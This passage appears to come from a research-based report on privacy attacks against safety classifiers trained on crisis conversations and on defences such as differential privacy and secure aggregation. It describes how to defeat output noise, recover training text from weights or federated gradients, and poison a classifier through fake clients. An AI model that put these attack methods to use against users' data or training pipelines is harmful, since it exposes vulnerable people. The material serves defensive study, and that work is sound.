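This attack would be awkward to use on a chatbot. The researchers could add a tiny amount of noise to an image, but the smallest change to a conversation is a different character or word, which can alter the meaning. The attacker would also have to submit thousands of near-copies of a suicidal conversation without the service noticing. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that query limits would stop a determined attacker, who could spread the queries over many accounts. But they measured accuracy on candidates split evenly between members and non-members, used models that had memorised a lot, and didn't test text. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes another label-only attack, reports that earlier ones identify few members at low false-positive rates. Showing only a banner therefore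 makes the attack considerably harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Which remedies work

Hughes and colleagues tested whether software could identify borderline conversations by their content, so that developers could remove them before training. They compared numerical representations of the texts' meaning and found no significant difference between borderline examples and others. They conclude that content-based filtering is ineffective, but they didn't retrain a classifier on filtered data. A developer could still find these examples the way the researchers did, by looking for labels to which a separate classifier assigns low probability, but deleting them would remove the hard cases that the safety classifier needs to learn.

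Adding random noise to the classifier's raw scores, before the model converts them to probabilities, worked better and required no retraining. Small amounts (a noise scale of up to 0.1) reduced the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 points and classification accuracy by less than one point. At a scale of 0.5, the attack's AUC against the smallest Llama model fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

If the service draws fresh noise for every query, however, an attacker can submit the same conversation many times and average the answers. Averaging *n* independent answers divides the typical size of the noise by the square root of *n*, so 100 queries reduce noise of scale 0.5 to about 0.05, which gives little protection. Hughes and colleagues didn't test this attack, but the weakness is well known. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) proposes a similar defence and explicitly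 assumes that attackers rarely repeat a query.

Formal privacy guarantees also weaken as the classifier gives more answers. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a procedure's output. The strength of the limit is given by a number called epsilon, and smaller values are stronger. *One Parameter Defense* (2022) shows that if each noisy answer has a guarantee of epsilon, *k* answers together have a guarantee of *k* times epsilon. A hundred answers that each have a strong epsilon of 0.1 therefore have a much weaker combined epsilon of 10.

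If a service always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker can't average out the noise by repeating a query. *MemGuard* (2019), an earlier defence that adds noise to scores, does this by deriving the random choice from the input. It rounds the input first, so an attacker can't get fresh noise by making a tiny change. Rounding suits images and numbers, but text has no equally simple equivalent, so an attacker could get fresh noise by rewording a greeting or adding a sentence about the weather.

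Adding noise to the scores also doesn't help if an attacker can tell from the predicted labels alone whether an example was in the training data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested MemGuard, which adds such noise, on a classifier trained on hospital records. It reduced a score-based attack from 84% accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, but their label-only attack stayed at 80%. Changing the training worked better. When they froze an existing image model and trained only its last layer, no attack did better than the crude method of calling every misclassified example a non-member. However, the model was less accurate than when they trained all of it.

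Developers who have too few positive examples often copy them so that the model processes each one more often, but this repetition can also increase leakage. Hughes and colleagues found that using every example twice raised the attack's AUC on borderline cases by 0.11 on average, and using each one four times raised it by 0.14, with a highest value of 0.955. The AUC for other examples stayed between 0.50 and 0.59, so a developer who checked only the average leakage could miss the increase on borderline cases.

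Paraphrasing the examples with another language model had the opposite effect. It lowered the borderline AUC by 0.08 with twice the data and by 0.10 with four times as much, and the classifier became more accurate than it was without the extra examples. The model still trains on each idea repeatedly, but no single wording recurs often enough to stand out. Paraphrasing is the most encouraging of the simple remedies, although an attacker who also submitted paraphrases might recover some of the lost signal. It would protect Dana against this test but not against a colleague who reads the training data, because a paraphrase of her message would still mention the twins and the drug cabinet.

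None of these remedies limits what the model memorises about every person, but adding noise during training can. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (Du, Liu and Cao, 2025) found that this greatly reduced membership inference against two GPT-2 language models.

### Can anyone get the text back?

Membership inference can only confirm that a text the attacker already has was in the training data. Recovering unknown text is much harder, because a classifier outputs a label, not words. Elmahdy and Salem (2023), in *Deconstructing Classifiers*, found a partial method for an attacker who has the model's weights. Developers usually build a classifier from a language model by replacing the part that predicts words with a part that predicts labels. The attacker puts the original word-predicting part back, hides one word of a sentence and uses the model to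 generate candidates for it. The attacker then restores the label-predicting part, tries each candidate in the gap, and ranks the candidates by how confident they make the classifier in the correct label.

To test this, the researchers planted short sentences in 10,000 Yelp reviews or Reddit comments and trained a classifier on them. One sentence was "My social security number is 1974", and the attacker knew all of it except the number. When the sentence was planted five times, the two numbers the researchers tried ranked between 547th and 1,474th on average, in a vocabulary of 22,413 entries. When it was planted 100 times, they ranked between 16th and 158th. The attack easily found the last word of "King James is the best", but an ordinary language model could suggest that word without access to the training data.

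The attack narrows down one missing word in a sentence the attacker otherwise knows, and usually leaves many possibilities. This is far less than recovering a whole crisis conversation. The attack could matter more if the attacker had a redacted transcript and the developer had trained on the original. The attacker could then try a short list of names in place of the writer's redacted name. Elmahdy and Salem didn't test this, but it would require far less information from the model than picking one word out of a whole vocabulary.

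*Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a method for generating whole texts. The method trains a text generator on data resembling the private set, then adjusts it towards sentences on which the target classifier makes few errors. These sentences may resemble the training data in subject and style without matching anything a real user wrote.

### Why publishing the weights adds to the risk

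Once a developer publishes a classifier's weights, attackers can run it on their own computers. They get exact probabilities and can make as many queries as they like without anyone noticing. Adding noise to the outputs no longer protects anyone, because attackers can leave it out. As with a copied dataset, the developer can't take the model back if somebody invents a better attack.

Published weights also allow attacks that queries alone do not. An attacker who has both the original language model and the finished classifier can compare them to see how training changed the weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calculates how training on each text in a large collection would change the weights, then selects a set of texts whose combined changes best match the direction of the real change.

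The first test of this method was on a classifier of news stories, using 1,000 passages selected from Wikipedia text that included none of the real training data. A new model trained on those passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. The gain was smaller on film reviews, where accuracy rose from 55% with random passages to 64% with selected ones, compared with 81% for the real data. Because the selected passages are substitutes for the real data, the method reveals what kind of text a developer used, but not what any particular person wrote.

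The risk to individuals is greater when the collection contains the real training texts. When Morris and colleagues raised the share of these texts from about 10% to 90%, the selected set came closer to the true data. Some of that improvement is automatic, because any method will pick more true examples from a pool that contains more of them. Still, they conclude that an attacker may be able to locate real training data this way. Someone with a large set of leaked chat logs could use the method to look for the conversations a company chose for its suicide classifier.

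Attacks on published weights are also improving. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the target model further and test how well it can reproduce a candidate text. This detected training data better than methods that only observe the model's existing outputs, and the paper concludes that weights hold more information about training data than earlier tests revealed. The experiments used models that generate text, so they don't measure how much a classifier leaks. But a developer who publishes a classifier trained on real crisis conversations is relying on attacks not getting much better than they are today.

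## Can noise in training protect each person and still let the model learn rare cases?

Noise can do both, but only if the developer has positive examples from enough different people. Differentially private training limits how much any one conversation can change the finished classifier, and the limit still holds if the developer publishes the weights. The method adds random noise during training, which makes the rarest kinds of examples the hardest to learn, and in a safety classifier's data those are usually the positives.

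### What the guarantee limits

Imagine training a classifier twice, once on a dataset that includes Dana's message and once on the same dataset without it. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different classifiers, some more likely than others. Differential privacy requires those likelihoods to be nearly the same with and without her message. Formally, a training procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

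Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

*S* might be all the classifiers that give Dana's message a score above 0.9. If epsilon is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so adding her message can make training at most 2.7 times as likely to produce such a classifier, apart from the small allowance delta (δ). Developers usually keep delta well below 1 divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that published one randomly chosen conversation word for word could meet the definition.

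*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that if delta is zero, studying the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a conversation was in the training data by at most e^ε. The table shows this limit for two starting odds.

| Epsilon | Most the odds can grow | Highest justified belief, starting from 50% | Highest justified belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
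| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The table makes an epsilon of 8 look almost worthless because it shows the worst case for any procedure with that epsilon. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that the formal guarantee fades as epsilon grows, so developers must check the protection afterwards. But the Gaussian noise used in private training leaks less than the worst case. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) argues that quoting a single pair such as epsilon 8 and delta 0.00001 significantly understates the protection. Under that paper's Gaussian model, the best possible attacker at this setting would guess correctly about 80% of the time on an even split of members and non-members.

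The limit applies to every possible result, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) lists three broad kinds of attack that researchers have used the limit to bound: membership inference, guessing a sensitive fact about a known person, and reconstructing whole records.

Nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken the guarantee, unless they go back to the training data. This property is called post-processing. Epsilon stays the same even if an attacker queries the classifier a million times, averages its answers or compares its weights with those of the original language model. Noise added to a classifier's scores, rather than during training, doesn't have this advantage.

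Each new use of the training data adds to the total privacy loss, and this accumulation is called composition. If one training run has a guarantee of (ε₁, δ₁) and a second has (ε₂, δ₂), the two together have a guarantee of (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). A developer who retrains on the same conversations every month, with an epsilon of 1 each time, could reach 12 by the end of the year, although more careful accounting gives a lower total. Trial runs to find good settings count too, even if the developer discards those models.

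The guarantee doesn't stop the annotators and engineers who handle the raw text from seeing it. It doesn't hide general patterns either. If hundreds of conversations show that access to lethal drugs matters, the classifier can learn this with or without Dana's data and may flag her next message because of it.

### How private training works

In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change with each weight. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. DP-SGD adds a cap, noise and a running account of the privacy cost:

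1. Pick a random batch, giving each example the same probability *q* of being in it.
2. Calculate a separate gradient *g* for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length ‖*g*‖ is greater than a fixed limit *C*, shrink it to length *C*. As a formula, the clipped gradient is *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖/*C*).
4. Add the clipped gradients together.
5. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ*C* to every number in the sum.
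6. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
7. Add the cost of this step to the total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen epsilon.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most *C*, so the developer can scale the noise to *C*. Otherwise, one very unusual conversation could produce a gradient too large for any reasonable amount of noise to hide. A larger σ gives a smaller epsilon but a noisier model.

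### Why rare positives suffer

At a base rate of one in a thousand, a batch of 4,096 conversations contains about four positives. Each can push the model by at most *C*, so together they can push it by at most 4*C*. The noise is the same size however many positives the batch contains.

If σ is 1, the noise in any single direction is typically about *C*, so four positives pushing the same way could overcome it. But the procedure adds noise in every direction. For a model with *d* trainable weights, the total length of the noise is about σ*C* times the square root of *d*. With 125 million weights, that is roughly 11,000*C*, compared with 4*C* from the positives.

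The model can still learn because the noise points in a different direction at each step and partly cancels out over a long run, while the positive examples move the model in similar directions each time. However, every step adds to the privacy loss, so the developer may have to stop training before the model has learned enough from the positives.

Clipping puts the same cap on every example's gradient, but Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025) show in *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* that this doesn't solve the problem for rare classes. Gradients from the same class tend to point the same way, so even after clipping they add up in proportion to how common the class is.

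One test used 8,192 invented examples in 255 classes. Basic private training fitted every example in the largest class, which had 1,024, but none in the classes with 128 each. A corrected version of Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, reached 47% accuracy on those middle-sized classes. Noise inflates Adam's estimates of gradient size, and the correction subtracts the noise's known contribution. In the smallest classes, with eight examples each, the corrected version reached only 9.5%. These figures are accuracy on the training examples, so they don't measure how well the model would handle new cases.

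Private training may make a classifier worse at detecting rare kinds of positives even when positives as a whole are common. Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, trained a model to detect smiles in 30,000 photos and varied the share of men. At an epsilon of about 5, private training widened the accuracy gap between women and men by 5.2 percentage points when 30% of the photos showed men. When only 30 of the 30,000 did, the gap reached 52 points. They suspect that unfamiliar examples produce larger gradients, which clipping shrinks more. If that also happens with text, a privately trained model would learn least from veiled or unusually worded disclosures, the ones Hughes and colleagues found most exposed to membership inference.

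### Why enriching the data is not enough

Developers can keep all the positives and discard most of the harmless conversations, so that half of every batch is positive. This stops the harmless examples from dominating training, but it doesn't reduce the noise relative to the signal from the positives.

Suppose there are *n*₁ positives, and each enters a batch with probability *q*. On average, they can push the model by at most *q* × *n*₁ × *C* per step. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *INO-SGD*, restate a bound in which the privacy cost of *T* steps is proportional to *Tq*²/σ². To keep the same guarantee over the same number of steps, a developer who raises *q* must therefore raise σ by the same factor. Dividing the push by the noise gives

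(*q* × *n*₁ × *C*) / (σ × *C*) = *n*₁ × (*q*/σ),

and since *q*/σ stays fixed, only *n*₁ can improve the ratio.

For example, a developer with 1,000 positives and 999,000 harmless conversations might use batches of 4,096, each with about four positives. If the developer cuts the harmless conversations to 1,000 and uses batches of 200, each batch has about 100 positives, or 24 times as many. But each conversation is now 24 times as likely to be in a batch, so the noise must be about 24 times as large. The bound is approximate, but it explains why private training is still difficult on a balanced dataset with few positives.

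Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, derived a similar result for a very simple classifier that separates two groups using a single number. When positives are rare, their limit on the error from privacy noise is roughly inversely proportional to ε × *n*₁, where *n*₁ is the number of positives. The ordinary error from a small sample shrinks only with the square root of *n*₁. Ten times as many positives would therefore cut the limit on privacy error by a factor of about ten and the sampling error by a factor of about three. A developer who halves ε needs about twice as many positives to keep the limit on privacy error the same.

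This favours large companies. A service with 100,000 real positives can afford noise that would ruin a classifier trained on a counselling charity's 500.

### Copies, blends and weights

Standard ways of correcting an imbalance can quietly break the guarantee. The simplest is to copy the positives. Rosenblatt and colleagues show that if a developer adds *N* copies in total and then runs a private procedure as if every copy were a separate record, the real epsilon is

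ε × (⌈*N*/*n*₁⌉ + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the developer has 1,000 positives and 99,000 harmless conversations. Matching the two groups takes 98,000 copies, so each positive appears 99 times and a stated epsilon of 1 becomes 99. The developer could restore the guarantee by putting one cap on all the copies of a conversation together, but then the copies would add nothing to the most that conversation can contribute.

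SMOTE, a widely used alternative, creates new examples by blending each positive with a similar one. This is even worse for privacy because one real record can influence many blends. Rosenblatt and colleagues calculated that with 10,000 records of 25 features each, a stated epsilon of 1 became 213. The problem grows quickly with the number of features, and a text classifier may use hundreds to represent each message.

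Class weights are safer. They make errors on positives count for more by multiplying the gradients from those examples by a chosen number. Rosenblatt and colleagues prove that the privacy guarantee survives if the developer applies the weights before clipping, since no example's gradient can then exceed length *C*. But clipping also limits the weights' effect. If *C* is 1, clipping shortens a positive's gradient from length 5 to 1. A weight of 10 raises the original length to 50, but clipping still shortens it to 1. For this reason, Tian and colleagues count reweighting among the remedies that clipping can cancel.

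Weights still matter when a positive example's gradient is shorter than *C*, or when they shrink the gradients of harmless examples. A developer could instead apply a weight of 10 after clipping, but would then need ten times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee.

Another option is to learn the data's overall statistics privately and then generate new records from them. The developer can generate as many positives as needed without raising epsilon, because of post-processing. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared this approach with three others on eight datasets of 336 to 11,183 records, at epsilons from 0.05 to 5. The generated data ranked first on every one of the eight measures except recall, where class-weighted logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, had the best average rank. A weighted neural network trained with DP-SGD came last on seven measures, including recall.

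That result doesn't settle the question for conversations. All eight datasets were tables with 6 to 32 features, and the generation method only works when there are few features. The neural network was also trained from scratch, whereas a safety classifier usually starts from a language model that has already learned a lot about how people write. The researchers used default settings for the private models because earlier work had suggested that some good published results depended on tuning runs that weren't counted toward the privacy loss.

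Tian and colleagues consider training in which each person sets their own epsilon. People with a stigmatised condition are likely to ask for stronger protection. Their data then influence the model less, so it performs worse for later users with the same condition. In a suicide classifier, people who choose strong protection could unintentionally make it worse at recognising others like them. INO-SGD reduces this effect by giving less weight to the less important gradients in each batch, while still giving each person the protection they chose.

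### Protecting a message or a person

A guarantee also depends on its privacy unit, which is how much the two datasets in the definition may differ. If the unit is one message, the guarantee covers single messages, and a person with 200 messages in the data has much weaker protection. By the simplest calculation, an epsilon of 0.1 per message becomes 20 for that person.

The number of records per person can vary widely. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had two emails in the training data, the average was 13.2, and one sender had 5,049. A chatbot's records may be similarly uneven, since some people use it once and others confide in it for months.

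Chua and colleagues compared two ways to protect all of a user's data. In the first, group privacy, the developer keeps at most *k* records per user and adds enough noise to hide all *k* together. A larger *k* gives the model more varied text but requires more noise. In the second, user-wise DP-SGD, each step samples users instead of records, averages the gradients from some of each user's text, clips each user's average to *C* and adds noise. DP-FedAvg, a federated method, does something similar when the data stay on people's devices.

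The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the Enron emails, the best result without noise was 18.6. At an epsilon of 8 for each user, group privacy scored 28.5 and the user-wise method 28.3. At an epsilon of 1, they scored 33.5 and 33.4. The choice of method affected perplexity far less than protecting whole users did. Perplexity rose much less on a set of book summaries, where the protected unit was a book. There, the user-wise method scored 27.3 at an epsilon of 1, compared with about 24.1 without noise.

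Neither experiment involved a classifier, but both methods have clear consequences for one. When the unit is a user, the number of people with a positive conversation matters more than the number of positive messages, so 1,000 positive messages from 50 people count more like 50 examples. Averaging can also dilute a disclosure, and a random selection will usually miss one positive conversation among 199 harmless ones from the same person. The developer could deliberately choose the positive one without weakening the user's guarantee, provided the choice depends only on that user's data.

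Even a privacy guarantee that covers all of a user's conversations doesn't fully protect someone whom several users describe, such as a suicidal man whose three siblings each ask a chatbot how to help him.

### What it costs on text

Early results on text were encouraging. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, froze a publicly available language model, RoBERTa-Large, and privately trained added weights that made up less than 1% of the total. Average accuracy across four language tasks was 90.3% at an epsilon of 6.7, compared with 93.4% for ordinary training. Larger models lost less accuracy. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-Large lost 2.4 points and the smaller RoBERTa-Base lost 4.1.

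More recent experiments show how much the details matter. In *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed adding noise in only a few dozen directions, chosen from the path the weights follow during a short first round of training. The table gives the method's accuracy with RoBERTa-Base at an epsilon of 4. Adapters, like LoRA, add a small set of weights to the model.

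| Training method | Short film reviews, two labels | MNLI, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 95.1% | 87.8% |
| Noise on all weights | 75.9% | 33.5% |
| LoRA with noise | 88.8% | 43.3% |
| Adapters with noise | 89.1% | 75.7% |
| New method, headline result | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| New method, directions learned with noise | 78.9% | 35.8% |
| New method, directions taken from another dataset | 90.1% | Not reported |

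The main result seems to lose almost no accuracy, but it appears to use directions learned from the private task without noise. If so, the stated epsilon doesn't cover the first round, in which those directions were learned. When Zheng and colleagues also made that round private, most of the gain disappeared, and accuracy on MNLI was barely better than guessing among three labels. Taking the directions from a separate public dataset avoids the problem. At the same epsilon, this version beat adapters by about 1 point on the short film reviews and by about 3.4 points on a set of longer ones.

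The comparison methods in that table also did far worse than in the earlier work. Yu and colleagues reached 83.5% on MNLI with RoBERTa-Base, with a somewhat looser epsilon of 6.7. Zheng and colleagues used batches of 32 for every method, which may explain part of the difference, since Chua and colleagues found that larger batches generally help private training. A poor result from one private training run therefore doesn't prove the task is impossible, although every further attempt on the same data weakens the privacy guarantee.

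The closest experiment to a crisis classifier is *DP-CARE* (Karpontinis and Soufleri, 2025), which used Dreaddit, a set of 3,553 Reddit posts labelled as stressed or not. *DP-CARE* froze MentalBERT, a language model for mental health text, and trained only the final layer. Only 1,538 of the 109 million weights were trained, so the noise affected few weights and could do less damage. The experiment clipped gradients to length 1, set σ to 1.1 and went through the data ten times. Epsilon was 1.13 after the first pass and 2.85 after the tenth.

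Noise lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only slightly, from 80.58% to 78.08%. The classifier caught 86.67% of the stressed posts but also wrongly flagged 38.76% of the others. (The paper elsewhere gives the recall as 88.67%, but 86.67% fits its F1 score.) The F1 score looks respectable because roughly half the test posts were positives. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the same error rates would make only about one alarm in 450 correct.

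Karpontinis and Soufleri suggest that noise made the model more sensitive to subtle signs of stress. But lowering the threshold can raise recall in any classifier, so researchers need to compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate before crediting the noise. The privacy guarantee covers one post, not everything a writer posted, and it doesn't cover the text used to build MentalBERT.

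Other recent results depend heavily on how many examples each class has. Instead of using DP-SGD, *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* (2026) privately builds a store of labelled examples that a language model uses to classify new text. Across seven tasks with 1,800 to 8,700 training examples, average accuracy at an epsilon of 5 was only 2.6% below the version without privacy. Four of those tasks had equal numbers of examples in each class, and none concerned a rare harm.

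Assigning diagnosis codes to clinical notes is harder. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.52 without privacy and about 0.26 for the best private method at an epsilon of 2. At an epsilon of 6, the best private method reached 63% of the non-private performance.

*A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) uses a method that combines gradients over many rounds so that a consistent signal builds up while the noise cancels. Recall for high-risk patients still fell from 78% to 65% when the researchers roughly halved epsilon, from about 13.4 to about 6.6. The data were tabular health records, and 17.1% of the patients were at high risk, a far higher base rate than that of suicidal messages.

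*FedMentor* (2025) points out that private training for mental health text has had little study. None of the experiments described here measured a privately trained crisis classifier's recall at a false-positive rate low enough for use when only one conversation in a thousand is a crisis. A company with real crisis conversations could run that test internally. It should report recall separately for veiled disclosures, since the overall figure could hide a drop in recall on these cases.

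### How private models hold up against attacks

Attack tests suggest that even a weak formal guarantee can give useful protection. Du and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on news articles and tried to identify the training examples. Private training reduced the attack's AUC from 0.978 to about 0.58, not far above guessing. Lowering epsilon further made little difference.

They also planted about 90 copies of a secret code in the training data, making up 0.25% of the examples. After ordinary training of all the weights, the model could output the code. The noise added in private training sharply reduced this memorisation even at an epsilon of 50, although the formal guarantee covered only one example at a time and was practically meaningless for a secret repeated 90 times.

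The training method affects how much performance the model loses to noise. Training all the weights gave the best balance of privacy and performance in these tests, and LoRA also performed well. Prefix-tuning, which trains a short set of extra inputs at each layer, lost so much performance that Du and colleagues advise against using it with noise. By contrast, training all the weights came last in Zheng and colleagues' table, but one study measured text prediction with GPT-2 and the other measured classification with RoBERTa.

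A developer whose classifier only triggers a banner might reasonably accept a large epsilon, because outsiders can't see the scores and the practical protection seems good. Publishing the weights requires a smaller epsilon, since Du and colleagues suggest that current attacks may be too weak to expose everything a privately trained model leaks. Their AUC is also an average over all examples, and they attacked models that generate text. Nobody in these studies ran the borderline attack from Hughes and colleagues against a privately trained safety classifier, so it isn't clear how much a large epsilon would protect the people whose conversations are easiest to detect.

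## Can the model be trained without collecting the conversations?

A developer can train a safety classifier on conversations that stay on users' phones or inside separate helplines. This method, federated learning, removes the need to store raw text centrally. But the model updates sent from each phone or helpline can contain enough information to reconstruct some of the text, so they need protection. The method also offers no easy way to label conversations that only the user can read.

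### How federated averaging works

In the standard procedure, federated averaging, each round has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the participants, known as clients, and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains that model on its own conversations.
3. Each client sends back an update, which is the change in every weight.
4. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model.

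The average usually gives more weight to clients with more data. If client *k* has *n*ₖ of the *n* examples in a round and changes the weights by Δₖ, then

new weights = old weights + the sum of (*n*ₖ/*n*) × Δₖ over all clients.

Suppose one helpline trains on 300 conversations and raises a weight by 0.2, while another trains on 100 and raises the same weight by 0.6. The shared weight rises by 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.3.

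Phones are awkward clients because each holds little data and usually takes part only while charging and on Wi-Fi. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained a Japanese model for its Android keyboard over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, only 23.9% contributed.

Institutions are easier to work with. Hospitals have jointly trained models on medical records, and banks have done the same with fraud data. Each helpline in a group would have reliable computers, many positive examples and staff qualified to label them. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) tested a similar arrangement for independent social media servers. Each server trained with peers whose data resembled its own, which improved detection of harmful posts by 12.69% over training alone.

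Training across millions of phones and training across five helplines need different privacy units. The developer can hide each phone's whole contribution in noise because there are so many phones. Hiding a whole helpline among five would take so much noise that the model could learn little, so each helpline has to protect its individual callers by adding noise during its own training.

### Why an update can give away the text

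Logistic regression shows the problem most clearly. It takes a text as a list of numbers *x*, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability *p*. If the label *y* is 1 for a positive and 0 for a harmless text, the gradient for one text is

(*p* − *y*) × *x*

for the weights, and *p* − *y* for the constant. A server that receives both can divide the first by the second and get *x* exactly. It also learns the label, because *p* − *y* is negative only for a positive. When a phone trains on many texts, their gradients mix and the division no longer works. But the update may still show that the phone holds a conversation marked as grooming, even if the server can't recover a word of it.

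Larger models can leak the words themselves through their gradients. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier with 300 million parameters and a text generator with 4 billion, using a server that sees one client's gradient. Each layer's gradient is a combination of that layer's inputs, which restricts what the text could have been. TIGER starts from random inputs, adjusts them until they fit the restrictions at 15 layers at once, and then looks up the nearest tokens (words or pieces of words).

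The table shows how far the recovered tokens overlapped with the real ones. Each text had 16 tokens, or about a dozen words.

| Texts in the update | Classifier, no noise | Classifier, light noise | Text generator, no noise | Text generator, same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 48.1% | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 80.9% | 20.4% | 99.1% | 92.9% |
| 8 | 71.0% | 21.3% | 92.2% | 83.9% |

An older attack that largely failed on the classifier scored between 6% and 23%, so scores near 20% may reflect little more than common words. Longer texts are also harder to put in order. On a single passage of 256 tokens, the newer attack scored 64.5% for recovering the tokens but 26.5% when their order also counted. Even out of order, words like "Friday", "keys" and "drug cabinet" would reveal a good deal about Dana.

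Another client can also be the attacker. Every client receives the shared model before and after a round, so it can work out the average update and subtract its own part. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues recovered other clients' sentences word for word from what remained (*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, 2026). Their method proposes likely sentences, calculates the gradient each would produce, and checks whether the average contains it. It then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences, which makes the rest easier to find. With four clients contributing 32 short film reviews each, the first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and later passes recovered another 49.

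That result is worrying if a handful of helplines train the model together, but less so if thousands of phones do, because recovery fell towards zero as the average covered more text. The attack targets models that learn to predict the next word and works fully on only one family of them. The abstract reports 100% precision, but with emails of up to 96 tokens, only two-thirds of the sentences the attack accepted were real.

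Capping the gradients didn't hinder this attack, but every level of noise the researchers tried reduced exact recovery to zero. This may be due more to the attack's reliance on exact checks than to the protection noise provides. Kalikman and colleagues found that an older server-side attack that also relied on exact checks failed when they added any noise, but TIGER still recovered most of the text from the same noisy gradients. They used fixed amounts of noise, not amounts chosen to reach a stated epsilon, so their results don't contradict the guarantee of differential privacy. The results do show that a developer can't assume the text is safe after adding a little noise.

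### Hiding each update inside a total

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, then one client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three phones have updates of 5, 2 and 8. The first and second share 40, the first and third share 17, and the second and third share 33. They send 62, −5 and −42, which look meaningless separately but add up to 15, the correct total.

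If a client, such as a phone, goes offline halfway through, its random numbers no longer cancel. Clients therefore give one another pieces of their secrets in advance, so that those still online can repair the total. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) warns that when a scheme adds up parts of updates in groups, the server could see parts of one client's update if every other client in its group dropped out.

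The total can leak information even when the method works perfectly. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that a server could extract general patterns in the clients' data from the total. Rare words can also expose an individual's data. In many models, training changes the entry for an input word only if the word appears in the text. If Dana's phone is the only one whose text mentions Eastmere, the total for that entry is her phone's contribution. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing the total for an entry only when enough honest clients have contributed to it.

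A dishonest server can also change the model it sends out. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes servers that alter the model for one targeted client so that the client's update reveals more. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) cites one such attack, Decepticons, which recovered accurate text from GPT-2.

*CQSA* (2026) points out that hiding individual updates from the server also makes sabotage by dishonest clients harder to spot. A groomer with a few hundred fake accounts could train the model to ignore certain phrases, and the server would see only the sum of all clients' updates.

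Secure aggregation combines well with noise. If each client adds a small share of the noise, the total can be enough for a formal privacy guarantee, and the server never handles an unprotected update. The noise also limits what the finished classifier reveals about its training data, which secure aggregation alone doesn't do.

### Moving the training into trusted hardware

Google has moved some of its training off phones. Its newer system uses trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a server that hide data even from the server's owner. They can also produce an attestation, a signed record of the software they are running.

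Each phone encrypts its raw training data and attaches a policy listing the programs that may use it. A key service, itself inside trusted hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs. Google publishes the policies and programs in a public log, so outsiders can check that the training adds noise before releasing a model. The text leaves the phone, but Google's staff can't read it if the hardware works as promised.

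This made private training more efficient. For the Japanese keyboard model, the system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them, while the older system had used data from 8.5 million phones in 38 days. Daly and colleagues also compared English models in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and people typed just as well with it. Its privacy loss, measured in zCDP, was a third of the older model's. At a delta of one in ten billion, a standard conversion gives an epsilon of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the older one.

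So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, while MentalBERT, the language model in the stress experiment described earlier, has 109 million. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the approach as replacing trust in the server's operator with trust in the hardware and in code that outsiders can inspect.

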